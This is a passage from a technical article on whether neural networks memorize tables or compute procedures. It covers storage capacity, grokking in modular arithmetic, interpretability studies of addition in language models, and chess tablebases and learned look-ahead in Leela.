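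Basareh and colleagues also fixed the width at 8 and searched for the largest dataset that networks of different depths could store. One layer stored 730 facts, two stored 1,580, four stored 2,560, eight stored 3,290 and sixteen stored 4,850. The sixteen-layer network stored less than seven times as many facts as the one-layer network. Counting all parameters, including embeddings, the networks stored about 1.9 to 2.4 bits per parameter, so depth did not greatly change storage efficiency. The deeper networks might have stored more with longer training, since they needed most of the fixed amount of training allowed to reach perfect recall.

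### Why the estimates differ

Two other measurements used data closer to an arithmetic table. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), a fully trained two-layer transformer learned a table that assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each pair of numbers in that range. It recalled 80% of the training examples, or 2.9 bits per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye found only 0.785 bits per parameter for small two-layer transformers learning random labels for four-token sequences.

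| Source | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | strings of random tokens | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, all recalled correctly | 2.04–2.19 for larger datasets |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | random table for pairs of numbers | 2.9 |
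| Song and Ye | random labels for short sequences | 0.785 |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In the biography experiments, the network had to learn English sentences as well as facts, but only the facts counted towards its score, whereas every token of a random string counts. The probability-based methods also count partial knowledge, while Basareh and colleagues treated a network that missed one fact as a failure.

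How much a network stores also depends on its training and architecture. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, compared with 1,000 for Allen-Zhu and Li, and tuned the training settings separately for each dataset. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically. A network that fails to learn the facts is therefore not necessarily too small. The more recent OLMo-3 architecture stored 6,240 facts at width 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14.

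No single number of bits per parameter applies to every network, but the range is narrow enough for rough calculations. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed language models from their factual knowledge, cites Allen-Zhu and Li, and Morris and colleagues, for a range of 2 to 4 bits. Assuming 2 bits instead of 3.6 less than doubles the number of parameters needed to store a table, while adding one digit to each input multiplies it by more than 100.

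### The price of an addition table

There are 1,000,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. Their sums run from 0 to 1,998, so a sum can take 1,999 values, and recording one takes log₂ 1,999 ≈ 10.97 bits. A table of all the sums takes 10.97 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need about 3 million parameters to store it. The same calculation gives the number of parameters needed for longer numbers.

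| Digits in each number | Pairs | Bits per sum | Parameters at 3.6 bits | Parameters at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 10.97 | 3 million | 5.5 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 14.29 | 400 million | 710 million |
| 5 | 10 billion | 17.61 | 49 billion | 88 billion |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 20.93 | 5.8 trillion | 10.5 trillion |

A network with seven billion parameters could store a table of every four-digit sum in about 6% of its capacity, but the five-digit table would need seven such networks. A network with a trillion parameters could store the five-digit table in about 5% of its capacity, but the six-digit table would need nearly six times that network's full capacity.

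These parameter counts assume that the network stores every pair separately and treats the sums as unrelated. Since a + b equals b + a, it could store each pair in only one order, which would halve the number of parameters. Sums near the middle of the range are also more common than those at the ends, and giving them shorter codes would save another 2.5% for three-digit numbers. With both savings, the six-digit table still needs nearly 3 trillion parameters.

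A network could also need more parameters than the table shows. In one test, Basareh and colleagues used a random two-input table of 96 subjects and 96 relations, like an addition table with scrambled answers. The smallest network that stored all 9,216 entries had a width of 45, or about 33,600 parameters including embeddings. That is 1.8 bits per parameter, half the rate assumed in the 3.6-bit column.

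Packing more information into each parameter is not a practical solution. Ignoring smaller factors, Vardi and colleagues' method could store the six-digit table with about a million parameters, but each would need about a million bits and the network would have about a million layers. Training is also an obstacle, because at 1,000 exposures per pair, even the four-digit table would take 100 billion training examples, and the five-digit table would take 10 trillion.

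Using the structure of addition reduces the storage needed far more than any of these adjustments. Column addition needs a table of only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. Each entry gives a digit and an outgoing carry, so the table contains about 860 bits, which 240 parameters could store at 3.6 bits each. The network needs additional parameters to bring the right digits together and pass the carries along.

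A network could also combine stored answers with computation. A table of three-digit sums with and without an incoming carry has two million entries and would take about 6 million parameters. A network could add six-digit numbers by using this table twice, once for each half of the digits. It would still rely heavily on stored answers, but it would need about a million times fewer parameters than the full six-digit table.

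A network of ordinary size that can correctly add six-digit numbers chosen at random therefore can't be using a full table, though it might still combine results from smaller tables. For three-digit numbers, even a modest network has room for the full table, column addition or some mixture, so its size doesn't show which it uses.

Song and Ye tested small networks that had enough capacity to store a table of answers. The task was division modulo a prime number, which has a finite set of questions for each prime. They trained each network on half the questions and tested it on the other half. For the prime 113, the answers to the 6,328 training questions take up about 43,000 bits, which about 55,000 parameters could store at 0.785 bits per parameter. Some networks with more than enough capacity to store their training answers learned to answer the unseen questions without first going through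 a memorization stage.

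## What training favours when both solutions fit

A network with enough parameters to store a table may still learn a procedure instead. Which one it learns depends on how large the weights must be for each solution, how many examples the network sees, and which solutions training can reach. Speed isn't a factor, because every layer runs in every forward pass, even when a solution needs only one.

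Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers. Developers often add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then stays large only if gradient updates from the training examples keep enlarging it, so weight decay works against solutions that need large weights.

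### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 wraps around like a clock, with the numbers running from 0 to 112 and then starting again, so 47 + 86 gives 133 − 113 = 20. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries and contains about 87,000 bits. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums. The network had about 227,000 parameters, enough to store the whole table even at Song and Ye's low rate of 0.785 bits per parameter.

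The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but did badly on the other 70% of the table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on these unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. A list of the training answers could not have supplied the unseen ones. When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found a procedure that adds angles.

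The network represents each number as a pointer on a dial. On one dial, the number x turns the pointer by 14x/113 of a full turn. Ignoring whole turns, 47 gives 93/113 and 86 gives 74/113. These add up to 167/113, which is 54/113 past a whole turn. The pointer for 20 is also at 54/113, so 20 is the answer. The network combines the angles using cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the matching formula for sines. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its pointer and the combined one, so the right answer scores 1.

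A single dial barely separates some of the candidates. The pointers for 12 and 28 are only 1/113 of a turn from the pointer for 20, so both score 0.998. The network therefore used five dials, with multipliers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the dial with multiplier 35, 12 and 28 score −0.99. If all five dials count equally, 20 has a total of 5, while 12 and 28 have about 1.4 each.

The sines and cosines of 113 numbers on five dials make 1,130 values, less than a tenth of the number of entries in the full table. Like schoolbook multiplication, the procedure combines a small table with calculation. Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output and confirmed that it relied on this procedure. Removing the part for any one of the five multipliers sharply increased the loss, while keeping only those five parts reduced it by 70%.

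The procedure developed long before the test results improved. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually switched to the procedure for the training questions, but the memorized answers still interfered on unseen ones. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar restraint never formed the procedure in these experiments.

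*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a similar method in networks trained on modular multiplication. These networks turn multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, which are exponents in modular arithmetic. With modulus 17, for instance, 8 is 5² and 6 is 5³, so their product is 5⁵, which is 14. Such a network needs to store only one logarithm for each number and can then add them on a circle.

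### Why more data makes memorizing expensive

The amount of training data strongly affects which solution a network learns. With 10% or 20% of the sums, Nanda and colleagues' network had not generalized after 40,000 passes. With 30% to 50% it generalized after a delay, and with 60% or more it did so straight away. Repetition also matters, because stored answers reduce the loss only if the same examples recur. Consistent with this, a network they trained on ordinary addition of five-digit numbers memorized first when it saw the same 700 examples repeatedly, but learned without first memorizing when it received new random pairs at every step, out of 10 billion possible pairs.

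Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation based on weight size. They use "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. Once a network answers its training questions correctly, it can reduce the loss further by raising the right answers' scores. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If two circuits fit the training data equally well, training with weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient one.

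Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new example needs another stored answer. A general procedure already gives the right answer to a new example, so its efficiency stays the same. With only a handful of examples, memorizing should be more efficient. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and above it the general procedure is more efficient. Generalization comes late in grokking because the memorizing circuit, though less efficient, is quicker to learn.

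Varma and colleagues first checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed tables. One gave correct answers to all questions, the other only to the training questions, and gradient descent could only adjust how strongly each contributed. When the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it was less efficient, test results never improved. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, test results improved without a delay.

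They then trained real networks on addition modulo 113 and measured how large the weights had to be to reach a given score. They used random labels to get networks that only memorized. To get networks that only generalized, they used large datasets and checked that the dials accounted for more than 95% of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the generalizing networks did not. The weight size needed varied considerably from one random starting point to another.

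The theory also predicts that a network can go back to memorizing, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until the networks answered every sum correctly, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed sums fell to almost zero, even though the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. As predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Most of the other tasks they tried gave similar results.

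Near the critical size, the two circuits can end up about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy on unseen sums, such as 83%. Others stayed at such a level for millions of passes before generalizing fully. So the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% of the data, or about 2,550 sums, might have generalized if they had trained it for much longer.

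These networks had room for the full table, so a network can switch to a general procedure long before it runs out of storage.

The critical size depends on the modulus and on how training begins. With modulus 401, Nanda and colleagues' networks memorized about 16,000 sums and never generalized, although that is more than the entire table for modulus 113. With 32,000 sums, they generalized immediately. Varma and colleagues' networks reached about 70% accuracy on unseen sums with some 2,000 training examples when they started from random weights, but with only 800 to 1,000 when they had already learned the procedure. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

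The theory predicts that the strength of weight decay doesn't change the critical size, but some evidence fits this less well. With modulus 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times stronger. The weaker setting might have worked with longer training, since stronger weight decay can speed up the switch without changing the critical size.

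### Is the size of the weights the cause?

Later studies support the importance of data more consistently than the importance of small weights. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) used networks of about 12,000 parameters to measure a threshold in how much of the task the training data must cover, and attributed this threshold to Varma and colleagues' critical size. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) studied addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. According to its fitted formula, doubling the training data cuts the time to generalization by about 75%, while doubling the model's size cuts it by about 17%.

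The same study found that the parameter norm at generalization was typically 42% of its value at memorization. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found that networks generalized near the end of a long decline in the size of their weights. Changing the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies, changed how quickly a network reached the threshold for generalizing but not the threshold itself. Musat (2025) proved in *The Geometry of Grokking* that once a network has memorized its training data, gradient descent moves it towards the smallest weights that still fit the data. The proof applies in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay.

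But networks can generalize while their weights grow. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports this for modular arithmetic without weight decay, which contradicts the view that training must reduce the norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites similar results on images and film reviews. It also cites an experiment in which a sparse network generalized faster than a dense one with the same norm, so the norm alone can't explain when a network generalizes.

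Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their account incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without weight decay. One possible mechanism involves the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that the method of adding angles maximizes the margin. If the margin grows faster than the weights would normally allow, the network becomes more efficient even though its norm rises. A rising norm therefore shows that the weights don't have to shrink, but efficiency could still influence which solution training favours.

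Claims about exact thresholds for weight decay also need care. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that networks don't generalize when weight decay is below about 1.0, however long they train. But it counted every network that took more than 150,000 steps to generalize as a failure. Nanda and colleagues' networks also generalized with a weight decay of 0.3.

Language models may have a similar data threshold. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites research in which these models generalized only once the training data exceeded a critical size, and larger models needed more data. Varma and colleagues expect more gradual transitions in realistic settings, where a model learns many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed, rather than just two.

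### Networks made only of tables

A network that only memorizes can also generalize, although these experiments treat the two as competitors. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) built networks entirely out of small lookup tables and trained them without gradient descent or a weight penalty.

The main task was to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection, and had 28 × 28 pixels, each either black or white. A single table covering every possible image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, a number with 237 digits, and 60,000 training images would fill almost none of them.

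Chatterjee's network instead had five layers of 1,024 tables and one final table. Each table had 256 rows, one for each possible pattern of eight input bits. Tables in the first layer each read eight randomly chosen pixels, and later tables each read the outputs of eight random tables in the layer before. For each row, training counted how often that pattern occurred with each of the two answers and stored the more common answer, breaking ties at random. Training finished each layer before starting the next.

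This network classified 89% of its training images and 87% of new ones correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The tables' average accuracy on the training images rose from 61% in the first layer to 74%, 83%, 87% and 88% in the next four. A table can always copy its best input, so it is at least as accurate on the training images as any table feeding into it, and it can often do better by combining several weakly predictive inputs.

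With 60,000 images and 256 rows, each row received 234 images on average. The tables therefore stored majority votes over many images instead of individual answers. When Chatterjee made the tables larger, fewer images shared a row.

| Bits read by each table | Rows per table | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Training accuracy with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 66% | 66% | 51% |
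| 4 | 16 | 81% | 81% | 53% |
| 8 | 256 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

A table that reads 16 bits has 65,536 rows, but there are only 60,000 training images, so at least 5,536 rows in each table hold a random guess. Networks of these tables fit the training images perfectly but did no better on new ones than networks of four-row tables. Networks of very small tables could still do well with enough layers. When Chatterjee used four-row tables to tell two digits apart, accuracy on new images kept improving up to 16 or 32 layers.

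Other methods did better on the main task. A convolutional network, a common type for images, reached 98%, and copying the label of the most similar training image reached 97%. On a harder task with colour photographs, Chatterjee's method and label copying both reached 63%, while the convolutional network reached 71%. Chatterjee's method is useful mainly as a counterexample. Researchers had argued that ordinary networks do more than memorize because they fit real labels more easily than random ones. Networks of tables showed the same difference, so the difference isn't enough to tell whether a network memorizes.

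They also show that limiting the size of each table can lead to generalization without weight decay. The limit forces different images to share rows, and depth lets the network combine those rows into a more complicated rule. Each table is in effect a gate with a few inputs, so the whole network is a circuit, and it is correct on most images it has never seen.

### Facts stored as positions in space

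Efficiency can explain why a network learns a short rule instead of memorizing a long list. It explains less about facts that follow no rule, such as which stations are next to each other on an invented railway, because a network has to memorize every such link. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks can still organize such facts in a way that lets them produce answers that were not in their training data.

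The test resembles a railway with a central station and up to 10,000 separate lines. The network learned which stations are adjacent and, for 75% of the lines, the route from the centre to the last station. For each remaining line, it received the last station and had to give the route. The first station after the centre is the hardest to find, because the network has to follow the line all the way back to reach it. A random guess among 10,000 lines is right 0.01% of the time.

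If the network stores the links as a table, which researchers call associative memory, each station has an arbitrary vector (a list of numbers), and a separate set of weights records which pairs are adjacent. Finding the first station then takes one lookup for every link back along the line. A transformer with enough layers can represent this chain of lookups, but learning it should be difficult, because getting most of the steps right gives no better answer than getting none right. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect training time to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

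Yet their 12-layer transformers learned the task on networks of up to 50,000 stations, with accuracy as high as 100% on the held-out lines. They succeeded even when their route training covered only the first station of each route. Mamba, a type of network without attention, also succeeded.

The transformer succeeded because stations on the same line had acquired similar vectors, even though most of them were never adjacent. To find the first station, a network only has to compare the vectors of the central station's neighbours with that of the last station and choose the closest match. Training has in effect traced the lines in advance, so the query takes one step instead of up to ten. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. When they fixed the stations' vectors at random values, the transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. Transformers also did no better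 than chance when the links appeared in the prompt instead of the weights, even with very few lines.

Similar vectors also appeared when the networks learned only the adjacent pairs, so the need to find routes doesn't explain why training produces this arrangement. A lack of room for a table doesn't explain it either, because in smaller tests the same networks stored all the links as a table when their vectors were fixed. In those tests, the geometry could also appear without weight decay.

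Gradient descent also reached the table much more easily, taking two steps in a wide network, compared with about 100 or more for the geometry. A preference for the solution found first would therefore favour the table.

The geometry doesn't save storage either. A table's size depends on the number of links and the geometry's on the number of stations, and these numbers are almost equal on such a railway. For 10,000 lines and 50,000 stations, Noroozizadeh and colleagues' formulas give about 780,000 bits for a table with links in one direction, or twice that for both directions. The geometry takes about 1.7 million bits, ignoring constant factors. The parameter norms are also similar. Varma and colleagues' theory therefore gives little reason to expect a geometry here, since the table isn't clearly less efficient and every link is already in the training data.

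Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simpler network, which has only one vector per item and no separate weights for storing pairs. Training keeps the broad patterns in the links and gradually filters out the fine ones. On a ring of 15 items, for example, the vectors end up in a circle that uses only two of the 100 available dimensions. Broad patterns reflect connections over many steps, so items that are close along the ring also have vectors that are close together. But this network can't store an ordinary table of the links, so the explanation doesn't cover why a transformer that can store one learns the geometry instead.

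The preference also depends on how training is set up. On the same ring, a network with larger initial vectors and a very low learning rate (the size of each adjustment) learned a pure table. Raising the learning rate or adding strong weight decay produced a geometry instead. The experiments used artificial graphs and fairly small networks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of storage inside a network with many layers.

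## Stored and computed parts in trained language models and chess networks

Researchers can push a small network towards learning a table or a procedure by choosing its training data. They can't do this with a finished language model or chess engine, so they change numbers inside it and measure how its answers change. They have found small tables and partial rules this way, along with calculations that combine them.

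### How one language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They first trained a more readable substitute for the model's feedforward layers, made up of 30 million units called features, of which only a few hundred are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They then followed how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

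The model adds 36 and 59 along two main parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that finds its last digit. In the first, features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates another for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

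Neither path has to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by up to 4 still identifies the right one. This is harder with longer numbers, because an estimate of a six-digit sum would also have to be within 4 of the true value. The exact path could cover more digits to allow a larger error, but that would take a much larger table.

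The table for the last digit alone needs 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the digits doesn't matter, while a table of all two-digit sums needs 10,000. The network has to detect particular digit pairs before it can compute a feature for "ends in 5", because each feature adds up its inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature computed directly from the digits switched on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four digits, so their totals have the same combined value as the totals for the first two pairs. At least one of them must therefore also pass the threshold, although neither pair adds up to 5.

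The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the digit 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for 9 produced 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is not exact.

The model also uses this table entry outside arithmetic questions. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, where a journal's volume number, 36, and its founding date determined the year of publication. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. One stored entry serves many kinds of text, but the model has to compute from the context that it should add and which numbers to add.

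When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The trace for that conversation showed the same features as before, so a model's description of its method is poor evidence of whether it looked something up.

### Partial rules instead of table rows

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar parts in four other language models: Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. They gave the models questions such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output at a time with its output for a different question, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if this made the right answer less likely or the other question's answer more likely.

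In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. About 200 units in each of the later feedforward layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for a high score.

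Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, that leaves 31 candidates. If other units raise the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and units for further patterns can separate those. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to a pattern of this sort. Removing all the units for one pattern cut accuracy on the questions that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because units for other patterns still supported the right answer.

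This model reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, which allows 501,501 additions with a result in that range. It has 3,200 units, or one for every 157 additions, so each unit must cover many of them. Yet the rules don't save storage. Each unit has about 12,000 weights, for a total of 39 million parameters, while a full table of the answers would fit into about 2.5 million at 2 bits per parameter. A lack of space therefore doesn't explain why the model learned rules instead of storing the table.

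The rules also fail in a way that a correct carrying procedure would not. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more matching units on average, but those units together gave the right answer slightly less support. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a collection of memorized rules that is something between an algorithm and a list of answers.

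Nikankin and colleagues examined published intermediate versions of Pythia and found that these rules developed gradually. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in the modular addition networks, which memorized first. But the earliest version they examined had already trained for 23,000 steps, so they could have missed a short memorizing phase.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar division of labour. Feedforward layers mainly use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers use fast waves to work out properties such as whether the answer is odd or even. The fast waves resemble the dials in Nanda and colleagues' networks. Nikankin and colleagues consider this only part of the mechanism, and note that the evidence came from models with extra training on arithmetic.

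A network trained only on addition can learn a more complete procedure. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it used. The transformer had far too few parameters to store a full table of sums. They then copied the trained parts into a larger network and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network used the copied parts for both operations.

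*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. In its experiments, replacing the internal values for one number with those from another question made the original answer less likely, mainly when the replacement was made in the early and middle layers. This fits the earlier finding that the later layers produce the answer after information about the numbers has reached the final position.

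*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses several kinds of prompt to search for circuits, including sums of more than two numbers and sums in words. It could test arithmetic on only one of its three models because the other two split most two-digit and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Much of the evidence therefore comes from models that represent short numbers as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

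### Complete tables for chess endgames

A chess endgame tablebase records the result of perfect play from every legal position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. Programs build it by starting from checkmates and working backwards to the positions from which a player can force one, continuing until no more results change. Because programs do all the searching in advance, a player only has to look up the positions that each legal move would lead to.

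In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that the seven-piece set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. That is about 0.35 bits per position. Recording a win, draw or loss would take 1.58 bits if all three were equally common and followed no pattern, so the files save much of that space by exploiting regularities in the results. Generating them took five months, partly on a machine that ran 384 threads at once. In one position, White needs 1,034 half-moves (moves by either player) to force a winning capture, and the table supplies the right move at each point without any search.

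Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90, to 3.8 × 10¹⁶, which would take about 1.7 petabytes at 0.35 bits each. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the full set is not expected soon, but the chess site released a partial eight-piece table in 2026. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn on the same file block each other's path to promotion. These make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those in real games, and they take 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes).

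Before this table, the program FinalGen could solve some of the same endgames, but it had to calculate each one from scratch. It also worked only when each side had a single piece besides the king and pawns. The table replaces that calculation with one or two lookups in compressed files, plus a little work to find and unpack the right entry.

### Moving search into training

A table for the full game is infeasible, but a network can learn from the results of many searches. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. Stockfish searches possible continuations before it scores a move, and it spent 50 milliseconds on each one. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one processor about 24 years.

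Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers to predict these evaluations. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. To choose a move, it evaluates each legal one, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the one it rates highest. It doesn't explore the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there.

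The network can't have stored its training data as a table. It sorted evaluations into 128 bins, so storing each evaluation takes up to 7 bits, and storing them all takes up to about 107 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could hold about 1 billion bits. It also saw each example fewer than three times, far less often than in Allen-Zhu and Li's storage measurements. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, but only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data, so a table of training positions couldn't explain this result.

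Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, with these results:

| Player | Work for each move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | one forward pass per legal move | 2299 |
| Leela's policy network, which picks moves directly | one forward pass | 2292 |
| Leela's value network, which judges positions | one forward pass per legal move | 2418 |
| Leela with search | 400 simulated continuations | 2858 |
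| Stockfish, as in the training data | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Stockfish, searching the whole position at once | 1.5 seconds | 2935 |

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with search. Adding search raised its rating by at least 440 points over either of its networks alone. The transformer finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. Under the usual rating formula, the transformer would score about 9% of the points against that version. Training therefore captured much, but not all, of what Stockfish's search found.

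The network still makes errors in winning positions. Several moves may fall into the highest bin, and the network can switch between ways of winning without ever finishing the game. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all were almost certain to win, so the player used some search in these positions.

In tests of smaller networks with the same number of parameters, depth affected how many puzzles they solved. Networks with two layers solved 55%, those with four solved 41%, those with eight solved 80% and those with sixteen solved 81%. Using 32 layers brought no further gain. A network that takes few sequential steps can still be slow. Ruoss and colleagues note that their models are too slow for computer chess tournaments with limited computing power.

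In later work, the strongest engines still need search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) used 54.3 billion chess evaluations, more than three times as many, but described a perfect copy of Stockfish as out of reach. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These ratings come from a different list, so they aren't comparable with the figures above.

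### Look-ahead in a single forward pass

A chess network that doesn't search could still compute future moves within its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activations one square at a time.

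In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though the rook is not there yet. To test this, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered position into the original one.

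Across 22,500 puzzles, the square of the player's second move, like h4 here, was unusually important. Changing it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares not involved in the player's first two moves or the change to the board, the most influential had an average effect of 0.55.

One attention head often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads pass information between squares along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues cut the connections that would carry information about what the later move achieves, the log odds fell by at least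 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test. A simple classifier predicted the later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

These results suggest that the network computes part of its answer after it receives the position. But search also shaped its parameters, because its developers trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same kind of training for a newer version. Training a network to predict the outcome of a search can therefore produce one that does some look-ahead itself.

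Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven half-moves ahead and represents several alternative lines, though this varies greatly between positions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a stronger Leela network and found largely parallel paths for different candidate moves. Such a network can compare moves without using extra layers for each. But it has only 15 layers, so it can't follow the tablebase's 1,034-half-move win one step at a time.

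### What tests on chosen questions can show

An intervention can show that a component affects the answer to a particular question, but not that the network uses that component for every question. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuits using 100 questions per operation, all of which the model had answered correctly. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 2.5% that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because they wanted positions in which look-ahead was likely. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

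Anthropic's researchers could check how individual features responded to all 10,000 two-digit additions, but they traced and altered the paths only on selected examples. Their substitute for the model had a reconstruction error of about 22%. They also took the attention patterns as given, so the substitute would miss any calculation that determines where the model attends.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined puzzles that Leela's policy network gets wrong, a kind that Jenner and colleagues had excluded. They converted the network's activations after each layer into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

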